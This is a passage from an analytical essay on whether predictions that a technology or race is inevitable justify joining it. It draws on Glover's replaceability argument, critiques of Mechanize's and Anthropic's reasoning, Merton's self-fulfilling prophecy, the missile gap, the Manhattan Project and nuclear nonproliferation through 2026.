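The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the view that consequences decide such cases, but doubted that people calculate them properly. *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) considers a scientist in George's position. The excuse that someone else would take the job anyway would also cover a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber. Glover asked what the scientist had left out of the calculation, rather than ruling such acts out absolutely.

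The argument overlooks what else the scientist could do. If he turns the job down, he can look for useful research, which a rival who does not care about usefulness may never do. Refusing on principle also influences colleagues by making weapons research slightly less respectable, whereas taking the post would only leave the disappointed candidates grumbling about the job market. Glover wrote that such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A scientist who accepts and secretly works slowly may also find that the constant deceit spreads to the rest of his life.

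Glover admitted that these effects will not always be enough. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. Glover also thought that a person who refuses only to keep his own hands clean may be leaving others to suffer for it. Whether to accept therefore depends on the facts of each case, including those about the replacement.

Those facts can be complicated, because the keener chemist would otherwise have had another job. If George refuses, the keener chemist gives up that job and someone else takes it. If George accepts, the keener chemist may join another weapons laboratory. Todd (2012), in a thesis on ethical careers, called this chain of replacements the "iteration effect". George's acceptance slows weapons research overall only if the keener chemist ends up doing something less harmful.

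### Five firms and one harmful product

Replaceability is harder to judge when several people could refuse together. Suppose five firms can each make a harmful product. If none abstains, the product will certainly appear. If one abstains, the chance falls to 95%, and if all five do, it falls to 20%, since a newcomer might still make the product. The table gives plausible values for the cases in between.

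| Firms abstaining | Chance the product appears | Reduction from the last firm to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | |
| 1 | 95% | 5 points |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points |
| 3 | 76% | 12 points |
| 4 | 55% | 21 points |
| 5 | 20% | 35 points |

Suppose the product would do $10 billion of harm to the public, and each firm would give up $1 billion of profit by abstaining. A firm that cares as much about the public's losses as about its own still has little reason to abstain alone, since it would lose $1 billion to prevent an expected $0.5 billion of harm. But if all five abstain, they lose $5 billion and prevent an expected $8 billion of harm. Adding up the 5-point reductions that each firm would achieve by abstaining alone gives only 25 points, compared with the 80 they could achieve together.

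Firms this conscientious are in an assurance game. A firm that expects two others to abstain will abstain too, because joining them can prevent $1.2 billion of harm. Firms that care only about profit would need a law or a penalty to make them abstain.

The lone firm's calculation also leaves out delay. Suppose the harm comes to $1 billion a year for ten years, after which a new safeguard makes the product harmless. If one firm's absence also delays the product by six months, the expected harm falls to 0.95 × $9.5 billion, or about $9.03 billion. Abstaining would then prevent $0.975 billion of expected harm, nearly as much as the lost profit.

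Differences in quality between the firms' versions can make abstaining more or less beneficial. If the firm that abstains is the most careful of the five, a worse version may take its place. If that raises the harm from $10 billion to $12 billion, the expected harm would be $11.4 billion, and abstaining alone would make things worse. The older chemist makes this argument for hiring George. If the firm is the most careless of the five, abstaining does more good than one would estimate from the 5 points alone.

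One firm's refusal can also set an example. If there is a 10% chance that it leads the other four to refuse, the chance of the product appearing falls to 87.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%). Abstaining then prevents $1.25 billion of harm, which is more than it costs. A 7% chance would be enough to outweigh the cost. But the firm must refuse publicly and give its reasons to have this effect. Williams set such effects aside for George because George had no public role, but a large company usually does.

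Responsibility is also hard to see from one firm's position. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice one missing bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of the total. By that reasoning, each of the five firms would be responsible for a fifth of the 80 points, or 16, rather than 5. Whether his conclusion extends to the firms is debatable because a product either exists or does not, although the risk of it comes in degrees.

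Fairness may also matter. Glover thought it unfair to stop helping push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip voting, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, replies that people who object to unfairness may do so even when it burdens no one. A firm that sells the product while the other four hold back would be open to both complaints if it took customers from them.

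The joint calculation is also incomplete, because it does not show how the firms would get from none abstaining to five, or who would check that they kept their word. Glover made a similar point about the question "what if everyone did that?" A state might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then be destroyed because no other state followed. A firm should not act as though its rivals had already agreed, but if it could persuade them, it should not treat their choices as fixed.

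### Mechanize: hasten it or wait

Barnett and colleagues wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". But since they accept that bans can delay a technology, people could also choose to delay automation, even if the rest of the essay is right.

The essay supplies the missing premise with a separate case for full automation, which rests on great material abundance, cures that lengthen billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But with that premise in place, the forecast adds little to the argument. People have a reason to build full automation if it is good, even if they could avoid it, and its inevitability is no reason to bring it about sooner if it is bad. The forecast matters mainly because, if true, it rules out a lasting future in which AI only assists workers, which some readers would prefer.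 The recommendation depends on the claim that the benefits will probably far exceed the downsides, which Barnett and colleagues do not estimate.

They also warn that countries that refuse AI will fall far behind and that companies that ignore automation will struggle. This is a version of the premise that those who resist lose too much. It gives a company a reason to adopt the technology once rivals have it, but not to help invent it sooner.

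Replaceability also weakens the essay's closing appeal to software engineers. If the course of technology is fixed, an engineer who joins Mechanize changes as little as one who refuses. Drago compared the company to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history yet wrote a pamphlet to start one. Marx could follow Chrysippus and reply that the revolution was bound to come through pamphlets. Barnett and colleagues could give a similar answer, or simply say that recruits would bring the benefits sooner. Both replies are coherent, but they imply that engineers' decisions matter. An engineer who thinks automation is harmful could then delay it by refusing to join.

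Drago points out that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another $500 million before he accepted. That suggests talent is very scarce, but it doesn't show how much difference one engineer makes to when the technology arrives. The offer reflects what the researcher was worth to Meta, and a company may pay a fortune to get ahead of its rivals even if the technology doesn't arrive much sooner.

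Drago also accuses Mechanize of using inevitability to excuse people who speed up a harmful technology. Mechanize's essay does not make that argument, though a reader could easily feel excused by it. That would be a mistake, because someone who cannot prevent automation can still decide whether to work on it.

### Anthropic: safer developers at the frontier

Anthropic's argument for its own existence is better constructed. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) says the company was founded in the belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren’t confident it will go well". *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the character the company wants its AI model to have, calls Anthropic's position "peculiar" because it builds something it considers potentially very dangerous. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like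 Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company's justification, a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

The prediction here is a condition, and the word "better" shows that the recommendation depends on a comparison of results, so "should" is not inferred from "will" alone. Whether the argument succeeds depends on whether Anthropic's participation improves the result.

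This argument resembles the older chemist's case for George taking the job, which relied partly on George working less zealously than the other candidate. But a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to work about as fast as its rivals, so the benefit must come from building safer systems or from changing what the rivals do.

A simple calculation shows how large that benefit has to be. Suppose that whoever builds powerful AI first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but that a careful newcomer would have only a 10% chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. Now suppose that its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds 3 points to every developer's risk. The overall risk rises to 20.5%, and the newcomer has made matters worse despite being twice as safe as its rivals at the start. In general, entry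 helps if

(chance of being first) × (safety advantage) > (extra risk from a faster race).

The newcomer would add to the left side by getting rivals to copy its precautions. If it persuaded them to cut their risk by 2 points, it could add 3 points of risk by speeding up the race and still do some good.

Anthropic's argument is therefore sound if the conditions in this table hold. Evidence of the kind in the right-hand column would count against it.

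| Condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic | Rivals release models sooner in response to Anthropic's, or build on its methods |
| Anthropic's systems are safer than those that would take their place | Outside testers find dangerous failures just as often |
| Anthropic stays more careful when care is expensive | It drops costly precautions that rivals do not match |
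| Its staff could not do more good elsewhere | Safety researchers outside frontier developers achieve more with similar resources |
| No workable agreement could slow everyone down | Rivals would accept binding limits that Anthropic opposes |

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally is some evidence against the third condition. It is not decisive, because the argument only requires a developer to be more careful than its rivals, which it can be even after dropping one precaution.

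In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 document, Matuschak found its case unpersuasive for two reasons relevant to the table. The document did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom Matuschak expected to face enormous pressure to speed up. It also did not explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other developers. Frazier is broadly sympathetic to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, but also advises some scepticism because of his large financial stake. Such a stake is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company, though it does not make an argument false.

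Any developer that thinks itself more careful than the others can make the same argument. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five will enter the race. Each could then cite the other four as proof that powerful AI is coming regardless. Wisor's conditions offer a partial safeguard. A developer that takes part only because worse ones exist should want rules that would bind them all, and outsiders can check whether it supports such rules when they would cost it money.

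### A test for the slide

Writers seldom state step 6 plainly, because ordinary words can hide it. "Must" is the most common. "AI must transform every office" is a prediction, while "companies must adopt AI" tells people what to do. "Have to" and "no choice" have the same double use. Three checks will usually expose the slide:

1. Replace each "must" with either "will" or "should". If the argument needs "will" in one sentence and "should" in the next, look for the premise that connects them.
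2. Keep the reasoning but substitute an outcome that nobody wants. "Criminals will use AI to rob pensioners, so we should do it first" is absurd, which shows that the prediction alone was never enough.
3. Ask what would change if this actor refused, and then what would change if all of them did.

Under the first check, "Automation must come, so Britain must lead it" becomes "Automation will come, so Britain should lead it." The missing premise might be that leading countries keep more of the profits, or that British companies would automate more carefully than others. Someone could investigate either claim, and either could be false.

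## How belief in a race can bring one about

A prediction about people can come true partly because it changes what they do. The sociologist Merton (1948) gave the classic account in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, using the example of an imaginary bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some of them hurry to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten others into joining, and within days a bank that could otherwise have survived for years fails.

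Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. This happens only in human affairs, since a forecast of the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. The people who predicted war can then cite it as proof that they were right.

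One way to test such a claim is to look for places where people acted on a different belief. White trade unionists in Merton's day excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so many did break strikes. But Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

A self-fulfilling prophecy can correctly predict an event that was not inevitable. If two countries race only because each believed that the other would, the race depended on what they chose.

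### The 60% threshold

Merton's depositors are in an assurance game, since each wants to withdraw money only if the others do. Likewise, each of the two states in Table B of the race argument wants to race only if the other does. The payoffs in that table determine how confident each state must be that the other will hold back before it will do the same.

Let q be the probability, in State 1's view, that State 2 will hold back. State 1 does at least as well by holding back as by racing if

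47.5q + 4(1 − q) ≥ 40q + 15(1 − q).

This simplifies to 18.5q ≥ 11, so q must be at least 0.595. Each state needs to think the other is at least about 60% likely to hold back.

Suppose each state initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 34.45 and racing 32.5, so both hold back and get 47.5 each. Then prominent people in both capitals start saying that a race is inevitable, and each state's estimate drops to 50%. The expected payoff is now 27.5 for racing and 25.75 for holding back, so both race and get 15 each. The states' aims and the danger of racing have not changed.

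The claim that a race is inevitable can start one even if neither government believes it. One government only has to suspect that the other does, because a rival that expects a race will prepare for one. A public declaration is riskier than a private forecast because each side knows that the other has heard it.

In Table A, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither talk of inevitability nor reassurance can change whether a race happens. Anyone who warns that race talk is dangerous is assuming that the payoffs are more like Table B.

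Changing the incentives can also stop an expectation from fulfilling itself. After the United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, most depositors had no reason to join a bank run even if they thought others would. An enforced agreement that penalises racing could likewise remove a state's reason to race, even if it expected others to.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and this expected shortfall became known as the "missile gap".

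The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how the official estimates shrank. The June 1961 figure appears in a memorandum published by the State Department, and the September figure appears in the department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles |
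| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the total deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers at one site, excluding those at the test range. The gap was in America's favour. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former adviser on nuclear war, as saying that the United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961.

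The Soviet government encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the country had organised "mass production" of ICBMs. Soviet secrecy made the boast hard to check, and American analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean that there were none. That was reasonable, but it meant that finding no missiles did little to lower the estimates. The estimates fell sharply only once satellites had photographed enough of the country to rule out most suspected missile sites.

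The fear had large effects. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode, reports that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. But officials did not only copy the supposed Soviet build-up. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that defence secretary Neil McElroy had ruled out trying to match the Soviet Union "missile for missile".

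It is less clear that the belief was self-fulfilling. The predicted gap never appeared, but a race in ICBMs did follow, and by mid-1964 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 205 to 235 launchers. The American build-up may have contributed to this growth, but the Soviet Union also had its own reasons for it. In their September 1961 estimate, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one, and that they had long wanted several hundred launchers. The episode is therefore good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up one side's build-up, but weaker evidence that it can start a race between two sides that would otherwise have held back.

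### The German bomb

Physicists had more reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb wanted to make sure the Nazis would not be the only ones with a bomb. The resulting Manhattan Project took up 0.4% of American economic output in 1944.

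Germany had already given up any serious attempt to build an atomic bomb. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this. Belfield and Ruhl, who think the missile build-up was a mistake, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the physicists were "surely right" to call for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew.

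By late 1944, there was evidence that the Manhattan Project was not in a close race with Germany. In November, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos, which was following the advancing armies through Europe, found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had joined the project with the British team, learned around that time that the Germans had abandoned their effort. He decided that he no longer had a reason to be there, and he left in December.

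Nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Rotblat later recalled that the colleagues he spoke to wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would end the war with Japan sooner, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Many people on the project had also never seen the evidence about Germany.

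The programme started because of a belief about a rival, but it continued after that belief was abandoned. By then the project had laboratories, factories and thousands of staff, and its leaders had found new uses for the weapon. Correcting a false belief about a race probably does more good before the spending starts.

The belief in a race with Germany fulfilled itself only indirectly, by helping to start a race with the Soviet Union. Germany had dropped out and never built a bomb, and the Soviet effort had barely begun. But Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward in time and gave Soviet spies designs to steal, so the Soviet Union could build its own bomb sooner.

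### Talk of an AI race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. They accepted that the description partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited number of skilled researchers and China had announced its aim of leading the world in AI. But they warned that the risks included less care over safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

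*Mainframes*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises the same worry that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety. It also treats public language about AI as an indicator of opinion. This makes the effect of race talk hard to measure, because such talk would become more common as a race grew even if it had no influence on the race.

A meeting in Shanghai during the World AI Conference in July 2025 suggests how the influence might work. The White House had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at the meeting said this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In the terms of Table B, an American announcement had lowered the Chinese estimate of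 q. But this is one person's account of a meeting, and it does not show that Chinese policy changed.

The same article questions whether China is racing towards AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Published plans are useful evidence of a government's priorities, but they cannot rule out a secret programme. The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme while party to a treaty banning such weapons. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have also said they want to build AGI.

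Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, has made a similar argument. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she adds that leaders who believe in a finish line but don't know where it is will conclude they can never slow down.

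Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, applied the idea to AGI. They trace claims of inevitability back to the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the advantages of superhuman intelligence were so great that people would stop at nothing to get it first. Fisher and Severini reply that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They also argue that confident predictions of inevitability depend on strong assumptions, such as that technology will keep improving exponentially. If governments and companies recognised how uncertain these assumptions are, they would have more room to choose.

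That argument combines two beliefs, and a government could hold one without the other. It might be certain that AGI is possible and still expect its rivals to hold back, in which case the payoffs in Table B would favour restraint. Doubts about feasibility have become harder to maintain because AI has improved very quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Their point about competition depends on what each competitor expects the others to do, not on those doubts.

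A rival's rush to win the race is also weak evidence that winning is worthwhile. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag in huge wooden horses before their enemies do. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

### Who gains from the claim

Many people who say that America must win an AI race would profit from the policies they recommend. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill on AI safety testing on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China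 had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

None of this shows that the claim is false. A man who sells umbrellas may be right that it will rain, but he would probably forecast rain in any weather, so his customers learn little from his forecast.

Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a rival is racing. A neutral analyst would report a race 80% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there was not, so her report raises the probability to 80%. A contractor with an interest in a race would report one 99% of the time if there was one and 90% of the time if there was not, so his report raises the probability only to about 52%. That is still a slight increase, so his interest is not evidence that the rival is holding back. If he said there was no race, the probability that he was right would be about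 91%, because he would say so 10% of the time if there was no race and only 1% of the time if there was one.

The missile gap shows why people's interests are a poor guide to whether their claims are true. The US Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet threat, made the highest estimates. In 1960 it expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of the next year, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Bird and Bird blame the worst exaggerations partly on self-interest. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to play the threat down. Their estimate was much closer to the truth, though still too high.

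Motives for race talk are often mixed. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay in Palladium magazine, attributes some of it to commercial interest, but also finds in the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei a deep conviction that the first to build advanced AI would take everything. Critics of the race story have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, which also backed some of the policy groups the article discusses. A reader can discount both sides' assurances and look at evidence that neither controls, such as how many advanced chips each country has and what its labs are building.

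### When the rival really is racing

People who doubt that there is a race are sometimes wrong. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that German rearmament in the 1930s set off last-minute build-ups in Britain and the United States. Earlier alarm would have given both countries more time. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly says that the race for the atomic bomb "really did matter" in the Second World War, which would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first.

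The payoffs in Table B reflect this danger. A state that holds back against a rival that races gets 4 instead of 15, a loss of 11. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 40 instead of 47.5, a loss of 7.5. A state therefore loses more by wrongly trusting its rival than by wrongly suspecting it, which is why the threshold is 60% rather than 50%.

That comparison treats the rival's choice as fixed. If a restrained rival sees the other side racing and joins in, each side gets 15 instead of 47.5, so mistaken suspicion leaves each 32.5 worse off. Which mistake is worse therefore depends largely on whether the rival is committed to racing or reacts to what it sees.

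Better information reduces both dangers, and Belfield and Ruhl recommend gathering as much intelligence as possible about rivals' capabilities and intentions. Such intelligence may be harder to get for AI than it was for missiles. A satellite can photograph a launch site, but software is much easier to hide, and also easier to fake. In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, they cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could pretend to have made a breakthrough and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work.

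Even when a race is real, a competitor can also try to slow its rival down. During the Second World War, Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor. Slowing a rival down is also risky, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If a radio station forecasts heavy traffic at five o'clock, enough drivers may leave early to keep the roads clear. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy".

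Such warnings are difficult to judge afterwards. CEPA's article criticises the Doomsday Clock, a symbol that atomic scientists have used since 1947 to show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself, for having "inaccurately predicted" disaster. The absence of a nuclear war is some evidence that the danger was smaller than the scientists thought. But warnings like theirs may also have helped prevent a war by pushing governments towards arms control. Anyone whose prediction fails could offer this second explanation, so it needs evidence that particular people heard the warning and acted differently as a result.

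People who warn about AI races have long worried that their warnings could encourage such races. The Foundational Research Institute (2013), a group concerned with reducing suffering, thought international cooperation on AI could be important, but cautioned against publicising the idea of an arms race too openly in case the publicity accelerated the race.

Table B helps explain when a warning will backfire. A statement such as "a race is coming, and it will probably end in catastrophe" makes each state less confident that the other will hold back, but it also makes racing look worse. Suppose the warning cuts that confidence from 70% to 50%, but also convinces both governments that racing alone carries a 70% risk of disaster instead of 60%. The confidence needed for restraint then falls from about 60% to about 41%, so both states still hold back. If the warning had changed only their confidence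 in each other, both would have raced, because 50% is below the original threshold of about 60%.

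## Arms races that were predicted and limited

In March 1963 a reporter asked US President John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time. Kennedy replied that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963).

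The competitive pressure behind this fear was real, because a country whose enemy gets the bomb has a strong reason to get one too. China's first test in 1964 alarmed India, which held its own first test in 1974. Pakistan then sped up the programme it had begun after losing a war to India. If most countries had reacted this way, Kennedy's figures might have been too low.

| Year | Nuclear states Kennedy feared | Actual nuclear states |
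|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15–20 | 7 |
| 2026 | | 9 |

The counts from 1970 include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Those from 1975 include India, which took years to turn its test device into usable weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

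Kennedy said nuclear weapons would spread "unless we are successful", meaning in the talks on a test ban, so he did not call the spread inevitable. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. This was less than Kennedy wanted, and it probably did little to limit the number of nuclear states. France and China refused to sign, and a country can build a simple bomb without a full test, as South Africa later did.

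Pessimistic predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons continued after the treaty. After India's test, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear weapons, according to an article on the history site Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did so.

### Treaty, inspectors and pressure

Most observers think the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) played the pivotal role in halting their spread, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). The treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and all other members. The five could keep their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear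 watchdog, check that members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 57 member states at the end of 1970 and has 191 now. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, notes that far more states legally renounce nuclear weapons than refuse to, although none can know what dangers it will face.

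Inspections are most useful to rivals in an assurance game, and Brazil and Argentina seem to have been close to this position. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. But Scheinman (2021) points out that both countries gave up their presumed weapons programmes after civilians replaced their military rulers. The new governments may have wanted the bomb less, in which case the inspections confirmed a decision the governments had largely made already.

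Governments used three other methods. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan, South Korea and others, which gave them less reason to build a bomb. Countries that sold nuclear technology restricted their exports after India made its test device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States also pressured allies that pursued a bomb anyway. In the mid-1970s it threatened its alliance with South Korea and the country's financing for nuclear power, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a Taiwanese scientist who had been spying for the CIA defected.

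Civilian nuclear power was a particular worry because it gives a country trained engineers and much of the equipment needed for a weapons programme. But the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that foreign governments are more likely to detect a secret weapons programme alongside a civilian one, and that a country that depends on nuclear trade has more to lose from sanctions. These effects exist largely because governments that feared proliferation created the inspections and sanctions. Miller therefore calls the fear of proliferation partly a "self-defeating prophecy", much like the warnings that Merton called suicidal.

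### Countries that stopped

About 31 countries have at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, according to *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017). Sixteen of them launched one, or 17 according to another summary of the paper, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. At least 14 countries therefore went no further than exploring the idea, while most of those that launched a programme acquired weapons. Exploring the idea may have meant little more than commissioning a study, so not all of these countries came close to starting a programme. Going by these figures, though, countries seem much easier to stop before they have committed money and staff. The Manhattan Project, which continued after the German threat had gone, is further evidence of this.

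South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its government decided in 1989 to dismantle its six bombs, as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left nearby Angola. It joined the NPT two years later. The government probably disarmed mainly because the threat had receded, though it also wanted to end the country's isolation.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons they inherited when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine had the third-largest stockpile in the world. It did not have operational control of the weapons, but it could have developed them into its own programme, according to a paper from the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025). In 1994 it agreed to hand them to Russia and received security "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The agreement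 kept Ukraine from becoming a nuclear state, but Russia's later attacks give other countries a reason to doubt such promises.

### Would the bomb have stayed rare anyway?

Six states acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, or about one every four years. Four more have done so in the 56 years since, or one every 14 years. The necessary knowledge and industry spread to more countries over that time, so a lack of ability cannot easily explain the slowdown.

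The comparison still exaggerates what the treaty achieved. The countries that wanted the bomb most would have built it early, with or without a treaty, so the remaining countries were less eager to build one. Of the four later states, only North Korea had joined the NPT before it built a weapon. This is weak evidence that the treaty restrained its members, because a country that wanted nuclear weapons could refuse to join, as India and Pakistan did.

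Lack of interest explains much of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. If about 31 countries ever explored building them, some 160 of today's states did not, and most of those gave up nothing by signing the NPT. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but cost explains less, because North Korea built them despite being one of the poorest countries in Asia, while Germany and Japan could easily have afforded them and did not build them.

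Coercion by the superpowers was important in stopping the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programs. This is not obviously coordination, since neither country stopped because a rival had agreed to stop. But the coercion was backed by an understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union, who drafted much of the NPT together. Each wanted to stop the other's allies from getting the bomb and was willing to restrain its own in return. Without that understanding, Washington would have found it harder to refuse West Germany a bomb, and Moscow would have had less reason to refuse help to its allies.

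There is too little evidence to say precisely how much coordination limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Scheinman, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, notes that so few states have built nuclear weapons that it is hard to generalise about why they do. Coordination most plausibly prevented some new nuclear states, but probably not all 16 that make up the difference between Kennedy's highest figure of 25 and today's nine.

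### Iran and the exceptions

Inspections have also failed. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. No country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons since then, but Iran could be next.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, but Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

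Before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs and is a short technical step from the 90% that weapons normally use. Inspectors from the UN nuclear agency are supposed to check such material every month but have been unable to since the bombing, according to the Associated Press report in Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. They were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

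The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. By then Iranian politicians were debating whether to leave the NPT, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. Members of parliament had introduced bills to leave but had not passed them by 23 November, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine Profile.

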